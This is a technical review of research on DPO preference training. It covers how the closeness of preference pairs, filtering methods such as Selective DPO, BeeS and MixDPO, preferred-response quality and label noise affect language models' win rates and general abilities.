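The most careful direct measurement is *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, a 2026 study by the independent researcher Ye Yuan. Yuan tested Qwen3.5-4B on questions about the reports that American companies file with the securities regulator. Yuan ran SFT on 862 examples, then trained on 549 preference pairs for 180 steps, repeating the preference training with eight random seeds. Training changed only small matrices added to 8 of the model's 32 layers, equal to 0.034 percent of its parameters.

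About two thirds of the pairs contrasted a long analytical answer with a shortened version that left out its figures, dates and section references. The rest contrasted two short commands for calling a software tool, identical except that the rejected command named the wrong tool. These commands are similar in text, but no pair in the dataset is close in quality, and the study describes its pairs as easily separable. The loss was a form of DPO that uses the average log-probability per token, plus a retention term to keep the preferred responses probable.

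Ye Yuan tested three tasks with 160 questions each. In extraction, the model reads a passage and returns a company's ticker symbol, a section and a filing date. In the JSON task, it writes a tool command. In routing, it assigns a question to one of five categories and answers with only the category's label.

Many studies report no significant change in a benchmark score, which can mean that the ability survived or just that the test was too small to detect a loss. An equivalence test requires evidence that any change is small. Before running six of the eight seeds, Ye Yuan fixed a rule that a task counts as preserved only if the whole 90 percent confidence interval for its change lies within 5 points of zero. This had to be true of the interval based on variation between seeds and, separately, the one based on variation between questions. The change also had to stay within 5 points in at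 least seven seeds.

| Task | Before | After | Change | 90% interval across questions | Seeds within 5 points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 | −1.80 to +0.86 | 8 of 8 | Preserved |
| JSON | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 | −5.31 to −1.95 | 7 of 8 | Not shown |
| Routing | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 | −34.92 to −25.47 | 0 of 8 | Not preserved |

The other two seeds repeated pilot runs, but leaving them out barely changes the results (−0.21, −3.33 and −32.50).

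Routing failed in two ways. Around the middle of training, the model began to invent labels, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". This error peaked at about 20 percent of answers and then fell to 11 percent. The model also chose the wrong valid label increasingly often, in 15 percent of answers early on and 26 percent at the end. Final accuracy ranged from 49 to 77 percent depending on the seed, so a single run could have given a very different impression.

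The scoring method mattered nearly as much. Partway through training, extraction accuracy was 62 percent under strict text matching. Most of the apparent errors were answers like "Item 1" where the key had "1", and accuracy rose to 99 percent when these were accepted. Someone who used only the strict scorer would have wrongly reported that the model's extraction ability had collapsed.

### Where the probability fell in that experiment

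At least 96 percent of the implicit margin came from suppressing the rejected responses, whose tokens ended up on average about a million times less likely than under the reference model. The probability of the preferred responses dipped slightly during training but finished about where it had started, presumably because of the retention term. Routing therefore collapsed even though the pairs were not similar in quality and the preferred responses had no lasting drop in probability, so neither condition is necessary for a model to lose an ability.

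The average log-probability per token of the correct answers to the test questions fell by 0.15 in extraction, 1.04 in the JSON task and 1.47 in routing. Accuracy losses followed the same order but weren't proportional to these falls. Log-probability fell 1.4 times as much in routing as in the JSON task, while accuracy fell nearly nine times as much.

The extraction task gives a clue to why. Ye Yuan also tracked wrong answers in the right format for that task, and these fell by 0.34 to 0.47 per token, more than twice as much as the correct ones. A correct answer can become less likely and still be the model's top choice if the wrong answers fall further. In the JSON task, the fixed format may have kept most answers correct despite a large fall, since 35 of the 45 new errors were in the one field that the model fills in freely. A routing answer is a single short label without that structure.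 These explanations are plausible, but Ye Yuan did not measure how the probabilities of wrong answers changed in the other two tasks.

Ye Yuan suggests that routing suffered most because a bare label is least like the long answers that most pairs rewarded. With only three tasks, other explanations also fit. For example, extraction, unlike routing, shared companies and filing sections with the preference data. Routing labels had also been part of the SFT data, so the model may have forgotten something it had only recently learned, which would be a narrower loss than a decline in general reasoning.

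The study's largest gap is that it has no run without the retention term, which trains the model to reproduce long answers and could itself have harmed the routing task. Without that run and another with only the retention term, the damage could have come from raising the preferred responses, lowering the rejected ones or the retention term. The study also covers only one small model, synthetic pairs and very limited parameter changes. Even the size of the margin depends on the weights used to measure it. It was about 7 with the compressed 4-bit weights used in training, and about 3 when Ye Yuan attached the same add-on matrices to the uncompressed model.

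### When the margin and ability diverge

In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) trained three models with 7 billion parameters at 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1, for 200 steps each, and scored them on 14 short test questions. The score is the right answer's average log-probability per token minus the wrong answer's, so a positive score means the model favours the right answer. In LLaMA-2-7B, runs with a larger implicit margin tended to score lower on logic, with a correlation of −0.91.

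This is a useful warning against choosing a model by its margin, but it is weak evidence of lost ability. Only three of the questions test logic, and Pollanen describes LLaMA-2-7B's logic as "frozen" across the runs. The strong correlation therefore reflects small changes in a score that was poor at every β. In Mistral-7B, the same correlation was +0.27. Pollanen also reports that Mistral's GSM8K accuracy peaked at β = 0.02 while its logic score was strongly negative, but the paper's table gives that score as −0.02, which is practically zero.

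Pollanen's other main finding is that damage from a high β persists. Mistral-7B scored −0.12 on logic after 200 steps at β = 0.02 and another 200 at 0.01, compared with +0.29 after 200 steps at 0.01 alone. But the first run was twice as long, and there was no run of 400 steps at 0.01 for comparison, so the extra training could explain the whole difference. None of these experiments varied how close the pairs were.

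*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) offers a theory of why alignment training reduces some abilities more than others. The theory assumes that safety and each ability correspond to directions in the model's internal representation, and that training can shift the representation only a limited distance. The "tax rate" for an ability is the squared cosine of the angle between its direction and the safety direction. At 90 degrees the rate is zero, and training can improve safety without affecting the ability. At 60 degrees the rate is 0.25, and training that keeps the ability exactly constant can achieve at most 87 percent of the safety gain otherwise possible.

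Squaring the cosine discards its sign, however. The tax rate is 0.25 at both 60 and 120 degrees, but a shift straight towards safety raises the ability at 60 degrees and lowers it at 120. A high tax rate therefore means that a shift towards safety strongly affects the ability, but the effect could be a gain or a loss. Ye Yuan notes that the uneven losses on the three tasks could be an instance of Young's theory, but hasn't measured the angles. The theory also has no term for how alike two responses are, so it can't be used to identify close pairs as the cause of a loss.

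### General benchmarks before and after DPO

Several recent papers check general abilities while mainly studying something else. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) uses preference pairs to update a model's factual knowledge, *RoadMapper* (2026) trains a model to plan research, and *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) builds reasoning models for Cantonese. The table compares each model immediately before and after ordinary DPO.

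| Paper | Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Style-Debiased DPO* | Qwen3-8B | Average of six benchmarks | 67.3 | 68.2 |
| *Style-Debiased DPO* | Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 80.6 | 81.6 |
| *RoadMapper* | Qwen3-32B | GSM8K | 79.8 | 78.1 |
| *RoadMapper* | Qwen3-32B | MBPP (programming) | 69.6 | 71.9 |
| *RoadMapper* | Qwen3-32B | LiveBench | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| *CantoneseLLM v2* | 8B model | Benchmark average | 49.0 | 59.2 |
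| *CantoneseLLM v2* | 30B model | Benchmark average | 61.9 | 64.2 |

Most of the changes are small, and most are upward. Xiaoyi Li's 2026 comparison of 20 DPO variants also found that general benchmark scores barely changed. If DPO routinely damaged general abilities, these tests should have shown it. However, none of the papers reports an equivalence test, and a loss of a point or two could go unnoticed.

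The large gain in the Cantonese 8B model is mostly a recovery. SFT had lowered its score by 20.5 points, and DPO restored half of that loss. In the 30B model, nearly all of the improvement came from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where answers had often run into the length limit. DPO cut the share of these answers from 34 to 8 percent, so the model probably improved by finishing more answers rather than by learning new facts.

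DPO also made the Cantonese models worse at following the required answer format. They were supposed to return only the letter of the chosen option, and compliance fell from 70 percent before DPO to 10 percent after. This resembles the routing failure in Qwen3.5-4B, where training that favoured long answers harmed a task that needed a very short one. In both cases, the content of the preferred responses is a simpler explanation than displacement.

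Longer training seems riskier. In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025), DPO and SimPO, a related loss without a reference model, lowered scores on general question-answering and commonsense benchmarks over several epochs. The size of the drop depended heavily on β. This fits the idea that squeezing builds up with repetition, but ordinary overfitting would produce the same pattern.

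The choice of data matters too. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models on five preference datasets. TuluDPO, a broad mixture, gave the best average results, while a dataset of coding pairs helped mainly with code. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports strong gains even from pairs in which both responses are weak, on tests including MMLU, GSM8K and a harder mathematics benchmark.

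### The missing test of closeness

No experiment described here isolates the closeness of paired responses as the cause of a general loss of ability. Lee and colleagues come nearest, because they deliberately varied the quality gap and tested reasoning outside the training domain. Results improved steadily as the capability gap between the two models that wrote the responses widened. But a smaller improvement isn't a loss, and replacing one of the models to change the gap also changes the style of the responses and the kinds of mistakes in them.

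Evidence on pairs with similar wording points away from capability loss. When Jiang and colleagues made pairs more alike through targeted edits, accuracy in mathematics and question answering went up. Pairs that a model finds difficult can lower its win rate, but win rate isn't a test of ability.

A proper test would train copies of one model on two sets of pairs, each with and without a retention term. The sets would have the same prompts, similar lengths and equally reliable labels, and would differ only in one kind of closeness. The test would track the probabilities of the preferred responses and of correct answers to unrelated questions, then measure mathematics, coding and knowledge with enough questions to establish equivalence. If close pairs lowered both the probabilities and the scores, and the retention term prevented both, displacement would be a credible cause. If the scores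 fell by the same amount while the preferred responses stayed probable, as they did in Qwen3.5-4B, the cause would have to be something else.

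## Removing or rerouting small-margin pairs

The simplest remedy for close pairs is to remove them. A filter scores each pair, drops those on the wrong side of a threshold, and leaves the rest for ordinary DPO. Published filters differ in what they score and how much they remove. Gao and colleagues score pairs by validation loss, which measures how difficult they are for the model. Deng and colleagues combine a reward model's margin with an implicit margin. Pang and colleagues use the gap between the dataset's own ratings, and they use the close pairs for SFT instead of dropping them.

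Removing small-gap pairs raises the average gap, but it also shortens training if the number of passes stays the same, tends to select better preferred responses, and removes many wrong labels. Any of these changes could explain an improvement in the model. For example, if a dataset has 60,000 pairs and each update uses 128 of them, one pass takes about 469 updates, or about 234 after a filter removes half the pairs. On a rating scale from 1 to 10, a pair with a gap of 6 must have a preferred response rated 7 or higher, while a pair with a gap of 0.5 may consist of two poor answers.

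### Selective DPO

Selective DPO, the filter of Gao and colleagues, keeps the easiest pairs, meaning those with the lowest validation losses. Computing these losses requires six extra models, each trained on half the data, which together take as much training as three ordinary runs. Gao and colleagues call them reference models, but they are separate from the frozen copy in the DPO loss. For UltraFeedback, Gao and colleagues keep the easiest half of the pairs and train on them in order from easy to hard.

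The table gives their results next to those of a later comparison by Pang and colleagues, who used GPT-4.1 as the judge. The first four columns of figures are AlpacaEval 2 win rates in percent.

| Model and training | Length-controlled, Gao | Length-controlled, Pang | Raw, Gao | Raw, Pang | Arena-Hard, Gao | Arena-Hard, Pang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 15.1 | 5.1 | 12.5 | 4.7 | 10.4 | 10.0 |
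| Mistral-7B, Selective DPO | 27.1 | 3.9 | 28.9 | 5.5 | 17.0 | 10.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 18.2 | 9.4 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 15.9 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO | 24.9 | 8.9 | 25.3 | 30.4 | 24.1 | 20.5 |

In the original tests, filtering raised the raw win rate by 10 to 16 points and the length-controlled rate by 7 to 12. In the later comparison, the length-controlled rate was slightly lower with the filter than without it, and Arena-Hard barely changed. Only Llama-3-8B's gain in raw win rate remained, and length may explain it, since Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Selective DPO tends to favour longer responses. Both tests seem to use the same released DPO models, yet those models' length-controlled rates were lower by about half or more in the later comparison. The choice of judge, perhaps together with the settings for generating answers, therefore matters as much as the filter does.

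The original comparison was also uneven. Gao and colleagues took the ordinary DPO results from another group's paper but tuned the learning rate for their own method. They chose to keep half the data after looking at win rates on the same 805 AlpacaEval prompts, with ArmoRM as the judge.

Their matched experiments are better evidence. They trained four models on UltraFeedback and on Argilla's 7,000 pairs, with and without the hard pairs, keeping the settings the same. Leaving out the hard pairs improved the win rate for all four models on both datasets. On UltraFeedback, including them lowered the win rate by about 9 points overall. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so the order made little difference.

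When Gao and colleagues sorted all the pairs from easy to hard, Mistral-7B's win rate on the Argilla data began to fall about 60 percent of the way through training. The hard pairs therefore undid some of the model's earlier gains. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40 percent, mixing random pairs into every batch, and raising or lowering the learning rate all failed to prevent the fall. The reversal is a crude test, however, because if 30 percent of those labels were wrong, reversing them all would leave 70 percent wrong.

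In Pang and colleagues' test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Selective DPO did worst, with a length-controlled win rate of 3.25 percent and a raw win rate of 1.12 percent, compared with 19.53 and 20.25 percent for ordinary DPO. Deng and colleagues had measured about 23 percent for the same model before any DPO, though under a different set-up, so this run must have badly damaged the model. Dropping half the pairs is unlikely to do that on its own. An unsuitable learning rate or a bad ranking of the pairs could cause such damage. The ranking could be bad if, for instance, Pang and colleagues reused the published validation losses, which Gao and colleagues had computed for other responses. The result suggests that the method may not transfer easily, but it is weak evidence against filtering in general.

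### Whether difficulty depends on the model

Gao and colleagues conclude that hard pairs harm a model when they exceed its capacity, so a pair that is too hard for one model can be useful to a larger one. To test this, they sorted the Argilla pairs from easy to hard for each of three sizes of Qwen-2.5 model and trained each model ten times. They fitted a parabola to the win rates over the course of training and took its peak as the best share of the data to use. That share was 64 percent for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71 percent for the 7-billion and 81 percent for the 14-billion.

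The trend fits their explanation, though it rests on one model family and one small dataset. A larger model may also be less sensitive to wrong labels, which would move the peak in the same direction. The printed examples suggest that both explanations apply, to different parts of the ranking. For Mistral-7B, the pairs near the 60 percent mark had correct labels but required skills such as long addition or Japanese-to-Filipino translation, while two of the three hardest pairs looked mislabelled. In a further test, a 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with a 3-billion-parameter model's ranking than with its own, so difficulty depends partly on the model, but much of the ranking carries over.

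If hard pairs are the ones that require skill, removing them could cause the model to lose that skill. Gao and colleagues' appendix gives some support for this. The table shows percent accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model | SFT only | DPO | Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 40.7 | 30.4 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.6 | 54.8 | 48.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 81.4 | 82.8 | 80.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 41.9 | 44.4 | 43.7 |

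All four models did worse on GSM8K with the filter than with ordinary DPO, and three ended below their SFT starting point. Gao and colleagues give two reasons for Mistral's large drop. Mathematical pairs are often among the hard ones, so the filter removes them. The filtered model also often gave the right answer in a conversational style that the scorer didn't accept. Keeping 60 percent of the pairs instead of 50 raised its accuracy to 28.6 percent, which is compatible with either reason.

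The filter raised win rates but lowered arithmetic scores in the same models. This bears on the fourth premise of the larger claim about close pairs, that removing bad pairs repairs damage to the model's abilities. The drop was narrow, since Mistral's score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, rose from 57.4 to 59.3.

### Equal numbers of clear and close pairs

A filtered dataset differs from the full one in both the pairs it contains and their number, so comparing the two can't separate these effects. Pang and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing UltraFeedback into three groups by rating gap and training Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 random pairs from each. Both AlpacaEval 2 win rates were highest for the widest gaps and lowest for the narrowest. The training loss also fell more slowly on the close pairs. The amount of data can't explain these differences, but the quality of the preferred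 responses could.

Deng and colleagues made a similar comparison and added a third kind of pair, in which the margin contradicts the label. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on 2,000 pairs at a time from three datasets, choosing pairs whose margins were most positive, closest to zero, or most negative. The figures are win rates in percent, as judged by GPT-4.

| Training pairs | Reddit summaries | Helpful and harmless dialogue | UltraFeedback |
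|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 at random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| External margin, most positive | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| External margin, near zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| External margin, most negative | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
| Implicit margin, most positive | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Implicit margin, near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Implicit margin, most negative | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| Both margins combined | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
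| All pairs | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

Training on close pairs did worse than training on random ones in all six comparisons, by 3 to 10 points. Training on pairs whose margin contradicted the label did worse by 15 to 57 points. The most harmful pairs were therefore those with a wide margin in the wrong direction. A filter based only on the size of the margin would keep these pairs. One that keeps the most positive margins removes both them and the close pairs, so it is easy to credit the removal of close pairs with a gain that mostly comes from removing wrong labels.

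The positive margins weren't reliable either. On the summaries, selecting the pairs with the highest implicit margins gave a win rate of 30.8 percent, well below random selection. On the dialogues, selecting the pairs with the highest external margins did slightly worse than random. These failures are why the two measures are combined.

### Selecting by two margins

Deng and colleagues call their combined filter BeeS. It limits each margin to a fixed range and rescales it to a number between 0 and 1, which they treat as the probability that the label is right. With $p_{\mathrm{ex}}$ for the external margin and $p_{\mathrm{im}}$ for the implicit one, the combined probability is

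$$P = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ex}}\,p_{\mathrm{im}}}{p_{\mathrm{ex}}\,p_{\mathrm{im}} + (1-p_{\mathrm{ex}})(1-p_{\mathrm{im}})}$$

If both values are 0.9, the result is about 0.99. If one is 0.9 and the other 0.1, the result is 0.5. A pair with 0.9 and 0.5 gets 0.9, the same as a pair with 0.75 on both. So the formula strongly penalizes contradiction between the measures, but a pair with a value near 0.5 on one measure can still rank high if its other value is high. The formula assumes that the two measures make independent errors, and the rescaled values are only rough substitutes for real probabilities.

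The theoretical argument for the filter concerns errors in the reward scores. If random error is much larger than the real gaps, the labels become effectively random and the model's learned parameters shrink towards zero. Selecting pairs with large measured margins pushes the parameters away from zero, because such pairs are more likely to have errors in the preferred response's favour. Deng and colleagues propose using the second bias to offset the first. The two are not guaranteed to cancel, and Deng and colleagues note that a model can overshoot without regularization or early stopping.

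In the larger tests, the filter kept 6,000 UltraFeedback pairs, about 10 percent of the dataset. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

| Training pairs | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 22.9 |
| 6,000 at random | 12.3 | 22.7 |
| 6,000 by external margin | 16.6 | 26.3 |
| 6,000 by implicit margin | 19.3 | 29.7 |
| 6,000 by both | 19.5 | 30.0 |
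| All pairs | 17.3 | 28.6 |

Cutting the data at random lowered performance by 5 to 6 points, so the full dataset, including its close pairs, was somewhat useful. Choosing the pairs well more than made up for having fewer of them. Nearly all of that gain came from the implicit margin, although combining the two margins had helped greatly on the Reddit summaries. The advantage over the full dataset was only about 2 points for these models. It was 6.5 points for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.2 for the 14-billion-parameter version, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that larger models can use more of the data. The 14-billion-parameter model's raw win rate still rose by about 3 points.

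### Choosing close pairs on purpose

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* recommends the opposite, favouring pairs with small implicit margins because they produce larger gradients. Deng and colleagues' results count against this, since training on pairs with implicit margins near zero gave results 3 to 6 points worse than training on random pairs. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Deng and colleagues computed the margins with a small model that had very little preference training. A margin near zero may have meant only that this model hadn't yet learned anything about the pair.

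Deng and colleagues also tested a rule called Low-Gap, based on the idea that a model learns most from pairs whose two responses are hard to tell apart. The rule scores how closely each response is tied to its prompt and selects pairs with nearly equal scores. With 6,000 UltraFeedback pairs chosen this way, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 28.2 percent, compared with 22.7 percent for random pairs. When the pairs consisted of that model's own answers, Low-Gap gave 35.0 percent, compared with 32.3 percent for the full dataset. For Llama-3-8B, Low-Gap gave a small gain on the first dataset and a small loss on the second.

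Pairs that are close by this measure can evidently be good training data. The measure doesn't depend on which response is better, so a pair can have nearly equal scores and still have a wide quality gap. Removing pairs for being "similar" without checking the quality gap would therefore be a mistake.

### The gap or the preferred response

Comparing equal-sized groups still doesn't show whether a model learns from the gap between two responses or from the better preferred responses that tend to come with a larger gap. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, separated the two by pairing the same preferred responses with different rejected ones. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after SFT and used a reward model to score several responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. The scores are negative because the reward model's scale has no natural zero.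 Each result averages three training runs.

| Score of preferred response | Average gap | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | | 12.7 | 62.1 | 76.8 |
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 | 64.9 | 81.2 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 | 64.7 | 81.3 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 | 64.2 | 80.5 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 | 64.0 | 80.8 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 | 61.9 | 80.5 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 | 62.6 | 78.0 |

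Widening the gap added only 1.4 points in one case and 0.8 in the other when the preferred responses were held fixed. Better preferred responses added 7 to 9 points with the gap nearly fixed. The set with a gap of 1.92 outperformed the one with a gap of 4.51 because its preferred responses were better.

A second experiment, by Pan and colleagues, gave a consistent result. When they kept the worst response to each prompt as the rejected one and improved the preferred one from "low" to "best", the win rate rose from 25.8 to 36.5 percent. When they kept the best response as the preferred one and varied the rejected one, the win rate stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 percent.

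Their mathematical analysis suggests why the rejected response matters less. They assume that the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt come independently from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$. The model that minimizes the DPO loss is then

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

If the two distributions are identical, the ratio is 1 everywhere and training leaves the reference model unchanged. If they already differ clearly, making bad responses worse mostly changes the ratio for outputs the model should avoid anyway. The formula predicts that pairs with no real gap teach nothing, not that they do harm. But it describes only where training would end under ideal conditions. Real training can do damage before it reaches that point, and pairs made by editing one response into the other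 violate the assumption of independence.

With the same preferred responses, narrowing the quality gap raised GSM8K by at most 0.3 points and changed MMLU by 0.2 points (last two columns of the table). All the DPO runs ended above the starting model on GSM8K. This experiment comes closer than the others to a direct test of whether small quality gaps damage general abilities, and it showed no damage. However, the narrowest average gap was 1.34 points, so none of the datasets consisted mainly of near-ties. Pan and colleagues also didn't report whether the preferred responses lost probability.

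### Varying the minimum gap

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments from 2024 that varied a filter's threshold. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote several answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o rated them and one answer of its own from 0 to 6. Answers rated 5 or higher could serve as preferred responses. Llama was then trained on the resulting pairs with the DPO loss, and the cycle ran three times.

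| Minimum gap | Pairs | Average rating, preferred | Average rating, rejected | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 5.78 | 3.70 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 5.81 | 3.39 | 37.7% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 5.79 | 2.01 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 5.82 | 1.42 | 37.4% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 5.97 | 0.92 | 38.1% |

The win rates differ by only 2.4 points and show no steady trend. Each comes from a single run, so their order could easily change if Tsai and colleagues repeated the runs. Pan and colleagues' results would lead us to expect this narrow range, because the preferred responses were about equally good at every threshold. The number of pairs fell by a factor of 82 with no visible loss, so data volume mattered little here either.

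The experiment has no unfiltered run, and even its loosest threshold excludes ties, so it can't show whether near-ties do harm. It shows only that a stricter threshold brought no clear benefit once the closest pairs were removed. GPT-4o wrote some of the training answers, rated all of them, and then judged the trained models, so the win rates may partly measure how much a model sounds like GPT-4o.

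Lee and colleagues found similar redundancy in mathematics. They ranked 16,500 pairs of solutions by the judged gap in reasoning quality and trained on the top 5,000. Accuracy on hard problems stayed within 0.65 points of the 60 percent reached with the full set, so the remaining 11,500 pairs added little but did no visible damage. Without a run on 5,000 random pairs, it isn't clear that the ranking helped. They also found that a wider gap between the two source models improves results outside mathematics. But they widened the gap by using a stronger model for the preferred solutions, so the quality of those solutions rose too, which is the weakness that Pan and colleagues identified.

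### Using close pairs for SFT

Removing a close pair also discards its preferred response, which may be a good answer. Pang and colleagues' method, MixDPO, keeps that response. It first applies DPO to the clear pairs, from the widest gap to the narrowest, and then applies SFT to only the preferred responses of the close pairs. Because SFT doesn't train against the rejected response, training on a close pair can't lower the probability of its preferred response.

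With a threshold of 0.5 rating points, 7,387 UltraFeedback pairs go to SFT. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.73% | 10.19% | 3.9% | 4.82 |
| DPO | 9.37% | 16.77% | 20.4% | 5.94 |
| MixDPO, threshold 0.5 | 14.42% | 36.65% | 16.6% | 6.17 |
| MixDPO, threshold 1 | 6.48% | 25.47% | | |
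| MixDPO, threshold 1.5 | 3.80% | 2.61% | | |

At the lowest threshold, MixDPO clearly beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but did worse on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 judging both. The gains were smaller on Mistral-7B, where the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 5.14 to 7.67 percent and the Arena-Hard score rose from 10.0 to 10.2 percent.

Raising the threshold sends more pairs to SFT, and the gains soon disappear. At a threshold of 1.5, half the dataset goes to SFT, and the model ends up no better than it started on one measure and much worse on the other. The likely reason is that SFT trains the model to imitate the preferred responses, which may be poor even when they are better than the responses they were paired with. When Pang and colleagues ran SFT on all of UltraFeedback's preferred responses, without DPO, Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate fell to 0.27 percent.

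SFT can work when the training responses are better. Pan and colleagues ran it on the best of several responses to each prompt, and their model's win rate rose from 12.7 to 35.8 percent, almost as high as with a form of DPO that used the same preferred responses. Lee and colleagues found that SFT made their model worse at mathematics when the solutions came from a weak model and better when they came from a strong one, while DPO helped with either source. So rerouting close pairs to SFT makes sense only if their preferred responses are better than what the model already writes, and the gap between the two responses in a pair doesn't measure that.

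The SFT stage's share of MixDPO's gain is also uncertain. Pang and colleagues found that this stage raised the length-controlled win rate compared with dropping the close pairs, without lowering the raw rate much. They suggest that SFT counteracts DPO's tendency to produce overly long answers. Most of the rise in the raw rate must then have come from the earlier, sorted DPO stage or from differences in training settings, since another group had trained the ordinary DPO model.

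In one robustness test, they swapped the closest tenth of the pairs with the next closest tenth, so that the closest pairs went to DPO and slightly clearer ones to SFT. The length-controlled win rate fell from 14.42 to 8.72 percent, below ordinary DPO. We should expect a drop if the closest pairs are uniquely harmful under DPO. But ordinary DPO trains on those same pairs and scored higher, so variation between runs or the position of the pairs late in training may explain much of the drop.

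MixDPO preserved arithmetic better than Selective DPO did. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B scored 38.5 percent after SFT, 30.5 after DPO, 28.5 after Selective DPO and 38.5 after MixDPO. All of Pang and colleagues' GSM8K scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests a sample of only 200 questions, so the 8-point recovery from DPO to MixDPO is uncertain. The recovery could also come from ending with SFT, which may restore the answer format required for scoring, rather than from keeping close pairs out of DPO. Sending 7,387 random pairs to SFT instead of the closest ones would help distinguish these explanations.

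## Wrong labels and ties

Filtering out close pairs may help partly because it removes wrong labels. The first premise of the larger claim treats close pairs and wrong labels alike, but wrong labels mostly don't lower the probabilities of both responses in a pair.

### What one wrong label does

Reversing a label swaps the two gradients in the DPO update. To first order, every change in log-probability keeps its size and switches sign. In the pair worked through earlier, training on the correct label lowered the log-probability of the better response by 0.01 and that of the worse one by 0.04, so training on the wrong label raises them by the same amounts. The table repeats the calculation for all three earlier pairs.

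| Effect of the correct label | Better response, correct label | Worse response, correct label | Better response, wrong label | Worse response, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They move apart | +0.02 | −0.07 | −0.02 | +0.07 |
| Both fall | −0.01 | −0.04 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Both rise | +0.04 | +0.01 | −0.04 | −0.01 |

A wrong label lowers the probability of both responses only in the last row, where the correct label would have raised both. About 18 percent of UltraFeedback pairs were of this kind when their gradients were measured on Llama-3-8B. If their labels are right, reversing them would make the first step lower both probabilities. A wrong label does harm in every row, though, because it moves the gap towards the worse response, whether or not both probabilities fall.

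Correct and wrong labels have equally strong effects only at the start of training. As the model learns to favour the better response, DPO gives correct labels less weight and wrong ones more. Suppose the model has learned from other pairs to favour the better response by an implicit margin of 2. A correct label then has a weight of 0.12β and a wrong one 0.88β, about seven times as much. If 20 percent of the labels on a group of similar pairs are wrong, their effects balance when $0.8\,\sigma(-m) = 0.2\,\sigma(m)$, at a margin of ln 4, or about 1.39. If 40 percent are wrong, they balance at only 0.41.

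### A single label on a true tie

In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) derive the margin that ideal training would produce. If γ is the true probability that the first response beats the second, this margin is log(γ/(1 − γ)), which is zero for a tie.

If a tied pair had many votes, DPO would bring its margin to zero, because half the votes would push the margin up and half would push it down. A typical dataset has only one label per pair, so no opposing label cancels the push. At a margin of zero, the DPO loss still falls as the margin grows, with a slope of one half. Training therefore moves the margin away from zero, toward whichever response the label happens to favor, and another pass over the data moves it further.

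Arbitrary labels can partly cancel across many tied pairs. Chen, Yang and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter translation model write 32 translations of each Chinese sentence. They paired the best with the worst to make a clear pair, and the two with the closest quality scores to make a tied pair. When they trained on both kinds with ordinary DPO, the average margin on the tied pairs barely changed.

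But an average near zero can hide large margins on individual pairs. When the model trained only on clear pairs, its margins on unseen ties averaged 0.7 with a standard deviation of 13.2 (at β = 0.1). It usually favoured one of two nearly equal translations strongly. Adding tied pairs to the training data cut the standard deviation to 4.8.

### How much noise training can tolerate

Gao, Alon and Metzler made the first systematic measurements in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024). They trained T5-Large, a model with 770 million parameters, to summarize Reddit posts and to continue helpful dialogues. They treated a larger reward model's labels as correct, corrupted them at rates from 5 to 50 percent, and trained with DPO. They then used the same reward model to compare the result with the model before DPO.

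Below 30 percent label noise, another 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 percent, it lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. At 45 percent, the trained model still beat the starting model more often than not. At 50 percent, it lost more often than it won, although in theory training should have changed nothing, because labels with that much noise carry no information.

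It made no significant difference whether the errors were random flips, were more likely on close pairs, or came from an inaccurate reward model. Raising β or the dropout rate, two common ways of restraining training, didn't reliably help.

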